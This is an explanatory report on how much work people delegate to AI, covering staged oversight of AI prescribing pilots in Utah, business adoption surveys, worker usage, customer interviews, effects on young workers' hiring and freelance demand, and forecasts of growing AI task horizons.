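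1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterward, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of the prescriptions once a week.

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. In the second, a patient may already have the drug when the physician notices the mistake. In the third, the physician may never see the mistake. The physician's work also changes, from deciding each patient's treatment to monitoring how well the system performs overall.

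Reviewing the treatment afterward is more acceptable if mistakes are easy to reverse, and a patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream the next day. The pilot includes only adults and excludes severe acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved creams and other treatments applied to the skin, using photographs of the face and answers in a fixed format.

The first stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If reviewers find no serious errors in n cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 flawless cases, as many as 3% of prescriptions could be seriously wrong, and after 500, as many as 0.6%. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree with the AI about up to 20 of 500 patients, though some of these disagreements may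 not be errors, since two doctors can also disagree when both treatments are reasonable.

Sampling makes rare errors slower to find. In a hypothetical system that issued 400 prescriptions a week, with one in 200 faulty, two patients a week would get a faulty prescription. A physician who reviewed a random 10% would see one every five weeks on average, and by then about ten patients would have been affected. The stages also end after a set number of patients. Setting a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage would tie the AI's independence more closely to its performance.

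Some doctors and lawyers object to the pilots. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to halt the renewals pilot over safety risks, and the state refused, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. Doctronic's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, but critics worry that the AI could miss warning signs or that patients with addictions could manipulate it (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive only its own rules. Under federal law, the acne system might count as a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration approval.

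### Four features that help predict delegation

People tend to delegate more of a task when they can easily check the result, when everything the AI needs is on a computer, when mistakes do little harm, and when no law requires a person to sign. The ratings below are rough and include software for comparison.

| Work | Can people check it easily? | Are the inputs digital? | Cost of a mistake | Must a person sign? |
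|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Often, with tests | Almost entirely | Usually low before release | Rarely |
| Legal drafting | Citations yes, arguments less so | Mostly | High | For court filings |
| Bookkeeping | Totals yes, classification less so | Mostly | Moderate | For audits |
| Customer support | Partly, since some customers give up silently | Mostly | Usually low | Rarely |
| Scientific data analysis | Partly, by rerunning the code | Mostly | Moderate | No, but authors answer for their papers |
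| Laboratory experiments | Only with further experiments | Partly | Varies | For some, such as clinical trials |
| Prescribing | Slowly, as the patient responds | Partly | High, but low for mild acne | Yes, unless a state waives the rule |

The four features explain much about where people delegate to AI. People delegate most in programming, which rates well on all four. Researchers use Claude far more for analyzing data than for gathering it, although they spend about equal time on the two. In medicine, Utah's regulators and Nolla Health chose a condition that an AI can assess from photographs and that rarely becomes dangerous.

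Law fits this pattern less well, because 94% of the UK professionals surveyed use AI even though mistakes are expensive and lawyers must sign their filings. The duty to sign doesn't prevent lawyers from delegating the draft, since partners have long signed work that junior lawyers drafted. But they must still do the final check themselves, which limits how much time they can save.

Customer support is an exception in the other direction. Klarna found that minor mistakes can add up to a loss of quality that matters to the business. A company might otherwise expect to automate nearly all of this work, since its inputs are digital, most mistakes do little harm and nobody has to sign off on it. Developing research ideas is another exception. It makes up a small share of scientists' sessions with Claude, even though a bad idea does little harm until someone tests it.

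Differences among people doing similar work are even harder to explain this way. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, which targeted people who work with quantitative data, 39% of economists regularly used coding agents, compared with 4% of education researchers. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents more than twice as often as tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names were about twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names, and the gap remained when Anthropic compared people in the same discipline and career stage.

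## How far delegation has spread across firms and workers

AI use varies as widely among businesses as it does among researchers. About a quarter of US businesses used AI by December 2026, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

Both numbers measure how many firms or workers use AI at all, not how much of their work AI does. An insurer counts as an AI user whether its staff sometimes ask a chatbot to polish a letter or it lets AI settle most of its claims. Official statistics mostly measure use in this way, so they give little direct information about delegation.

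### Why surveys disagree about how many firms use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks US employers whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". The bureau then widened it to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that has ChatGPT write its advertisements could answer no under the old wording and yes under the new one.

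About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the question's old wording, and 18% did between November 2025 and January 2026 under the new wording. Most of this jump probably came from the change in wording, because the share then stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Poleg's *Firms using AI* shows the change as a break in the series for the same reason.

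Adoption has continued to rise since then. Just over 21% of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed. Their older predictions were too optimistic. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%.

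The result also depends on whether each firm counts equally. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of extra questions that the Census Bureau asked that winter, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. If a town had nine firms with ten employees each that didn't use AI and one firm with 110 employees that did, 10% of its firms would use AI, but that one firm would account for 55% of employment. All 110 employees would count toward the 55%, even if only two of them used AI.

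Large firms are more likely to use AI. About 37% of US businesses with at least 250 employees used it from December to May, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 employees, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Part of this difference arises because a firm counts as a user if anyone there uses AI. If every employee independently had a 1% chance of using AI, a firm with ten employees would have a 10% chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 250 employees would have a 92% chance. Far more than 1% of workers use AI, yet the actual share among large firms is much lower than 92%. The managers who answer the survey probably don't know about every use, or don't count private use of a chatbot as the firm's.

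Statistics offices outside the US ask different questions. Statistics Canada found that 12.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the 12 months before the second quarter of 2025, twice the share a year earlier. The wording is close to that of the old US question, but a firm that used AI only once, the previous fall, would count in Canada and not in the US. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put adoption at 20% in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Its survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which raises the figure.

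| Survey | Firms covered | What counts as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, old question | Employers of any size | Producing goods or services, last two weeks | Mid-2025 | About 9% |
| US Census Bureau, new question | Employers of any size | Any business function, last two weeks | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| Same, weighted by employment | Employers of any size | Any business function, last two weeks | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
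| Statistics Canada | Employers of any size | Producing goods or delivering services, last 12 months | Second quarter of 2025 | 12.2% |
| Eurostat | At least ten employees | At least one of several listed AI technologies | 2025 | 20% |

In the EU, 55% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 37% in the US. These figures don't show that large European firms are ahead, because the survey questions differ. Eurostat lists technologies such as speech and image recognition, which may remind a manager of a camera system that inspects parts on a production line. American managers get a general question about AI and may think only of chatbots.

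### From using AI to giving it tasks

The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI is a rough measure of how deeply the firm has adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the US firms that had adopted AI by that winter used it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales. The 43% that used it in four or more functions make up about 8% of all firms. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, only 50–60% used AI at all.

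A function still covers many tasks. Earlier, in winter 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked firms more directly whether AI was doing tasks that employees used to do. Among firms using AI, about 27% said it was, and about 5% said it had changed how many people they employed, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024). Only about 5% of all firms used AI at the time, so roughly 1.4% of all firms had given it such tasks.

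The models of early 2024 could do much less than current ones, so the 27% is probably too low for today. But a firm could give this answer after handing AI one minor task, and the question doesn't distinguish a task that AI completes from one it speeds up.

### What workers report

Workers report much more AI use than firms do. The polling company Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. The earlier figures in the table come from two articles by Gallup's Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, each based on a survey of more than 23,000 employees.

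| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Every day | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The share of employees who use AI daily rose by 60% in a year, while the share who use it at all rose by less than a fifth. About 22% of AI users used it every day in 2025, and 30% did in 2026. The growth in the overall share of users therefore understates how much the role of AI in people's work has grown.

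Some employees use AI without their employer's involvement. In February 2026, half of employees told Gallup they used AI, but only 41% said their organization had adopted it, so at least 9% of all employees used AI without reporting that their organization had adopted it. Gallup's sample also includes government employees, whom a survey of businesses leaves out.

US workers used generative AI for 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers how long they spend using it. About 37% of workers used generative AI for their job at the time, so the average user spent about 15% of their working time with it, or six hours of a 40-hour week.

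Hours of use are an imperfect measure of delegation. Someone who spends five minutes instructing an agent to write a report and ten minutes reading the result has delegated more than someone who works on the report with a chatbot for two hours, but adds only 15 minutes to the total. If people move from chatting to delegating, hours of use could fall while AI does more of the work.

### Executives, spending and profits

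Surveys of executives give much higher adoption rates than the Census Bureau does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines surveys, some run by central banks, of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI. Over two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years.

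The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. They may have underestimated the change, because AI has improved quickly since the survey, but their answers show how little most firms had reorganized around AI by then.

Payment records don't depend on what a manager remembers or counts as AI. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks the share of its US customers that pay for AI products. That share was about 45% in fall 2025, several times the Census rate under the old question. Ramp's customers include many young technology companies, which explains part of the gap. Its records exclude free chatbots and AI that comes with other software, and a payment doesn't show whether anyone uses the product.

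Financial results measure delegation less directly but matter more to the business. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. According to Platformer, 12% said AI had both increased revenue and reduced costs, while 56% said they had got nothing out of it.

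Employees are more positive. In May 2026, 65% of those in organizations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency, and 17% called the effect extremely positive. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the benefits are concentrated in individual tasks, with less effect on broader workplace systems.

Both groups can be right. An analyst who finishes a report two hours early and spends the time on email has saved time, but the company earns no more. Colleagues may also spend more time checking the result. A study by the software company Workday, cited by Platformer, found that longer reviews of AI-generated content offset much of the time employees said they had saved. Many companies also can't trace a change in profit to any one cause, so some of the other 63% may have benefited without knowing it.

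### What 58 of Anthropic's customers described

Interviews at 58 Anthropic customers, which the company published in November 2026, help explain why one firm delegates a process and another doesn't. Surveys with fixed answers can't explain this. The company's researchers recorded nearly 300 uses of AI at US businesses that included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies, publishers, manufacturers and startups built around AI.

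Where people described the result of a use, it most often helped the company produce more or better work. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account on a Chinese business site, and AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) together give the following shares:

| Main result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output, better quality or new products | 55% |
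| Lower costs | 19% |
| A direct benefit to employees | 7% |
| No business value | 19% |

Among the uses that raised output, about half sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved quality or led to new products. Nearly all the benefits to employees were relief from tedious work. Only 1% of uses gave people more time off.

These are shares of uses, so a tool that formats slides counts as much as a system that runs half a department, even though such uses differ greatly in value. The tools people rated less valuable were often aids for presentations or quick data queries, which employees could adopt without changing anything else about their work. The more valuable uses usually came with new roles or a new division of work.

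Some companies combined several jobs into one. For example, one person might do the work of a product manager, designer, developer and tester, or handle a customer from first contact through after-sale support. Other companies moved people to work they previously had no time for. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning for a progress update and write a daily report for the client. An agent can now do this, and the manager spends the time discussing more important problems with clients.

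AI has also let people without technical training make their own software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that its language was called Python. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers classified about 100 pieces of software built with AI. About 80% automated manual tasks, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced existing software. Much of this delegation therefore involves small chores and may never appear in a company's plans for AI.

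Two thirds of the companies said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Some didn't replace employees who left, but more found they could grow without adding as many people as before. Six startups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many employees on average. A smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more.

Layoffs were rare by comparison. Two companies had eliminated jobs through automation, and five had dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI. These counts leave out losses among outside suppliers. Nine companies had cut contracts for software development, customer service, legal work and similar tasks, often with suppliers abroad. One financial company dropped more than 100 overseas contractors who worked on data and software.

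The researchers chose the 58 companies for variety, so the two-thirds share can't be generalized to American business. A sample of customers also leaves out firms that tried AI and gave up. Interviewees reported the results themselves, and there was no comparison group. A manager who hires less in a weak year may also find it easier to credit AI than to admit that sales were slow.

The companies also vary in how much work they delegate to AI. At one startup, the chief operating officer spent 90% of the operating budget on AI and 10% on people. That puts the startup closer to AI companies than to the typical firm in the Census survey. At Anthropic, for example, Wilmers and colleagues counted six agent hours for every employee hour.

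### From buying a tool to delegating a process

Anyone with a subscription can ask AI for a draft. Delegating a whole process, such as approving documents or reporting on building sites, also requires changes that usually only the company can make.

An agent first needs access to the information its task requires. It can write the daily site report only if news from each site reaches it in a usable form, and in many companies that information is in someone's inbox or head. Some of the 58 companies built shared data stores and secure places to run software so that staff in sales or operations could query business data with AI. Such systems also need continued funding. One company's internal chatbot stayed very basic because it was hard to update and had no budget.

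Next, someone has to change the work itself, but in many firms the employees who understand a process best can't. "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work," a director at a hotel services company told the researchers. Managers have that authority, but they may automate something nobody wanted automated. One law firm's central team built several tools that the intended users hardly used.

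A working system can also fail because employees oppose it. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report on the interviews, describes companies that shelved finished automations after staff objected or the new division of work proved uneven, including a law firm that went back to its old process.

Employees often have good reasons to resist automating their work. A company usually needs its experts to write the instructions and judge the results, and one interviewee compared helping to building their own coffin. Others keep quiet about what they have automated. An executive complained that employees hid the time they saved so they could walk their dogs. A paralegal wouldn't tell two partners how he got such good letters from AI because he saw his method as an advantage over colleagues.

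The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) draws a similar lesson from employers' experiments. Companies met resistance when they applied AI to tasks workers enjoyed, and found it easier to start with tedious ones. The first task a company chooses may therefore affect whether employees help apply AI to the next.

Checking AI's work was the obstacle mentioned most often. Interviewees mentioned having too much AI output to review 49 times, resistance from employees 43 times, the need for experts to review and test the work 42 times, skeptical customers 13 times, and regulation four times. These counts don't measure how serious each problem was, but they suggest that people's time and willingness limited most of these companies more than the law did.

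One company introduced an AI tool to help its staff approve documents. It hoped to double the number each reviewer handled and to cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers could soon finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Management considered offering gift cards to those who sped up. The time per document doesn't show whether the slower reviewers were reluctant to do twice the work for the same pay or were reading more carefully.

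Someone also has to be responsible for the result after the launch. At one company, the chief investment officer found that AI had based financial forecasts on outdated assumptions. An equipment maker learned that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but gave up the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them.

Someone also has to maintain the software that employees build themselves. One team replaced a product that cost $10,000 a year with its own tool for tracking deals. The head of operations at a large law firm considered building a recruitment tool, but decided against it after comparing the cost of upkeep with subscriptions of $30 to $100 a month. Nobody wanted the recruiting manager to spend part of the job maintaining software.

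Many of these costs hardly depend on how much work the AI does, which makes delegation harder for small firms. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a month and a person spends 30 minutes on each, for a total of 500 hours. If AI drafts every decision, a person checks each one in 10 minutes, and maintaining the system takes 40 hours a month, the total falls to about 207 hours. With the same upkeep, an insurer with 50 claims a month would go from 25 hours to about 48. It would need 120 claims a month to break even on hours, before paying for the AI.

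The time the larger insurer saves depends heavily on how long the checks take. If each claim needs 25 minutes of checking instead of 10, the company saves only 43 hours a month, even though AI still drafts every decision.

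## What hiring and freelance demand reveal

An insurer that saves 293 hours a month by having AI draft its claims decisions frees up nearly two employees' working time. It could employ two fewer people, or keep them and take on more customers. AI does the same share of the work on each claim in both cases, but only the first appears as a loss in employment data.

### Why replacement and new demand can cancel out

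Suppose a translation agency spends an hour on each of 1,000 documents a month, and AI cuts this to half an hour. With the same number of orders, the agency needs 500 hours of human work instead of 1,000. If it halves its price and gets 2,000 orders, it needs 1,000 hours again. More generally, if AI makes people s times as fast and the price falls in proportion, the hours of human work change by this factor:

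s^(ε − 1)

Here ε, the price elasticity of demand, is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. With s = 2, human hours fall by 29% if ε is 0.5, stay the same if it is 1, and rise by 41% if it is 1.5. AI saves half an hour per document in all three cases, so hours worked don't measure how much the agency delegates.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists higher demand as one reason an occupation could survive even if AI did many of its tasks. Customers may also want to deal with a person, or an institution may need someone to hold accountable.

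The two effects can also fall on different people. A company that hires three fewer juniors and three more seniors stays the same size, but beginners have a harder time getting in. The most informative studies therefore compare age groups within occupations. If AI replaces workers, hiring should weaken most where people use it to automate tasks. If AI raises demand for the people who direct it, their employment or pay should rise.

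### The 19% gap among young workers

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. It follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month.

The researchers scored each occupation with beta, the 2023 measure of theoretical exposure. They then sorted the occupations into five groups by score and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

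| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell 11% from its November 2022 level. That left it 19% lower than if it had grown by 10%, as it did for other young workers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

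Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The share of young workers leaving their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. Similarly, Anthropic has shifted away from hiring junior technical staff, and many of its customers said in interviews that they had reduced hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at delegation more directly by combining the payroll data with Anthropic's usage logs, which separate automation from augmentation. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Augmentative use had no clear relationship with their employment, but for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. One possible reason is that AI can replace knowledge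 learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

This result depends on one company's logs, and the share of automated use in them also changes when users move between products. But the relationship between automated use and young workers' employment was similar in later releases of the logs, so it doesn't depend on one unusual sample.

Since ChatGPT's release, base pay has followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employers may adjust pay more slowly than hiring, and the data leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

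### Interest rates, overhiring and earlier trends

Critics of the study, including economists at Google, responded as soon as its first edition appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One objection is that higher interest rates can also make firms hire less, because borrowing becomes more expensive, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

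To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records going back to 2018. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, and still 17.8 points lower after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it could miss some of the effect of rates on software companies and other office employers.

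Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer beginners afterward, but that can't explain why the gap also appears elsewhere.

A harder objection is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers could work from home and many others couldn't, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by about November 2022, and the other 17 came later. If the end of the boom were the whole explanation, relative employment should have stopped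 falling near its old level. But it has kept falling for more than three years, even as interest rates stabilized and then fell.

The timing makes a temporary shock less plausible, but it doesn't rule out another lasting change that affects young office workers, such as remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much more of the pattern in online professional profiles and job postings.

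Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation narrows the gap the most, to 9.1 points. In the researchers' larger set of firms, with records from 2021, the same adjustment narrows it from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The right adjustment is hard to choose because occupations more exposed to AI tend to have more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35%. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the knowledge people learn in college, but it correctly removes a separate cause if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared.

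The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The ADP figure for the same period is 13.2 points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the survey. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations, so 19% is a poor estimate for the whole country, and the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

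The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

### Unemployment and hiring in other data

Anthropic looked for job losses in the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30% who have none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has not changed detectably since ChatGPT's release. The comparison could miss changes smaller than about one percentage point, but it would have shown a doubling of the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%.

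Unemployment is also a poor measure of weak junior hiring. The survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or analyst. Graduates may also return to school or take a job in a less exposed field.

Anthropic therefore measured how many 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs each month. About 2% started one in an unexposed occupation, and this share stayed stable. The share starting in the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024, and its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% below its 2022 level. That result is barely statistically significant, but workers over 25 show no such decline. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just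 explained*. He also said that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened over the past year.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked what 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations said about their AI use to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. This is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, because the study relies on workers' reports of their use instead of inferring it from an exposure score. It is weaker evidence about today's agents and about people whom employers never hired.

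The pattern in France is nearly the same as in the ADP data. Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the UK.

The Canadian evidence gives less support to an AI explanation. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI. Young people depend most on new openings, so any general slowdown in hiring hurts them first.

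Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports the largest estimate of missing jobs, from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US. They estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

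More than half of the 1.5 million is therefore growth that didn't happen, and the size of that part depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The decline also seems to conflict with the ADP data, in which even the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4%. But the ADP study follows only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and surviving firms tend to grow faster. White-collar jobs and highly exposed jobs also aren't the same set.

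### Freelance work

Delegation to AI could show up in freelance markets sooner than in payrolls. A freelance contract usually covers a defined task rather than a whole job, and a client who gives the task to AI can stop posting it. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* adds that companies owe freelancers no severance. Among Ramp's business customers, freelance marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while spending on AI models grew. The first figure dates from a year before ChatGPT, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

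The first effects of generative AI on freelancers were small. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study of Upwork after the AI releases of 2022, in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes another study, of more than three million postings on a large platform, which found that demand fell significantly for translation, copywriting and simple programming, but that AI created work in other areas.

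In a more recent independent study, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

The UCLA researchers also examined what predicts whether a freelancer gets work. In exposed categories, the combined predictive power of profiles, education, work history and client ratings fell by about 7.8%, while a freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor. Demand also moved toward cheaper freelancers. Clients may care less about a writer's skill if they can improve a weak draft with AI. Or freelancers may now use AI to polish their profiles, which would make a good profile less informative.

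Counts of job postings show much larger declines. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites the data company Vollna's analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. Entry-level postings fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026. But the overall market shrank by 19.1%, so about two thirds of the entry-level decline matches the general decline, which may have several causes.

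Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. Projects in the Remote Labor Index were also small, with a median cost of $200, yet the best agent completed fewer than one in six to a professional standard. That index, however, concentrates on design, video and 3D work, and models are much better at writing and translation. Clients who do a small job themselves with a chatbot may also accept a result they would have rejected from a paid freelancer.

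Upwork (2026) reports that new contracts in generative AI and creative production rose 90% while average earnings per contract fell 13%, which implies that total earnings in the category rose about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). Earnings per contract may have fallen because clients ordered smaller jobs or because more freelancers competed for them.

In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study, *Work at the Frontier: AI's effect on freelance work*. It found that demand was shifting between services as AI use grew, and that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives these differences between AI-related work and other work in the same subcategory and month:

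| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price postings | 52% higher |
| Hourly rate in postings | 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | 41% more |

The AI-related projects seem to involve more hours but pay only slightly more per hour. On hourly contracts, 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would raise total pay by about 43%, although the figures for rates and hours come from different samples. Building an AI tool for a business may take longer than an ordinary programming job, so the larger budgets don't show that using AI makes a freelancer's work more valuable. Both companies also benefit if people believe that AI creates well-funded projects.

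The larger budgets are consistent with the 13% fall in earnings per contract. Upwork compared one category of work with the same category a year earlier, while the joint study compared AI-related projects with other projects from the same period.

### From missing jobs to delegated tasks

Even the 19% gap is small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. A 19% shortfall in that group is about 1% of all jobs in the sample (10% × 57% × 19%). If AI caused the whole gap and now does all the work the missing employees would have done, it has taken over about that share of jobs.

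The missing jobs could greatly understate how much work people delegate to AI, because employees who keep their jobs also give it tasks. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, yet the company has continued to hire engineers. The missing jobs could also overstate delegation, because a manager might leave a junior position empty if they expect AI to do the work next year, even if nobody has given it any of that work yet.

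A missing freelance posting is just as ambiguous. The client may have handed the task to an AI agent, done it themselves with a chatbot's help, passed it to an employee or dropped the project. Only the first clearly counts as delegation to AI, but all four have the same effect on the number of postings.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would give more direct evidence of delegation. But growing firms may adopt AI sooner, and AI can also affect firms that don't use it. An insurer that delegates its claims work to AI may lower its prices and win customers from a rival, which may then cut jobs without having delegated anything. In that case, the comparison would show the AI user hiring and the rival shrinking, even if AI had reduced the two firms' total employment.

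## Whether delegation of expertise will keep expanding

Hiring data reflect AI that firms adopted months or years ago, so they are a poor guide to how much work people will delegate. Those who expect delegation to grow rapidly cite AI's rising test scores and signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Others expect slower growth because organizations took decades to adapt to earlier technologies and because tests leave out much of what experts do.

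### The case for rapid expansion

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, makes a detailed case for rapid expansion. Its case starts from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8. If the horizon kept doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight, a full working day, in about six months.

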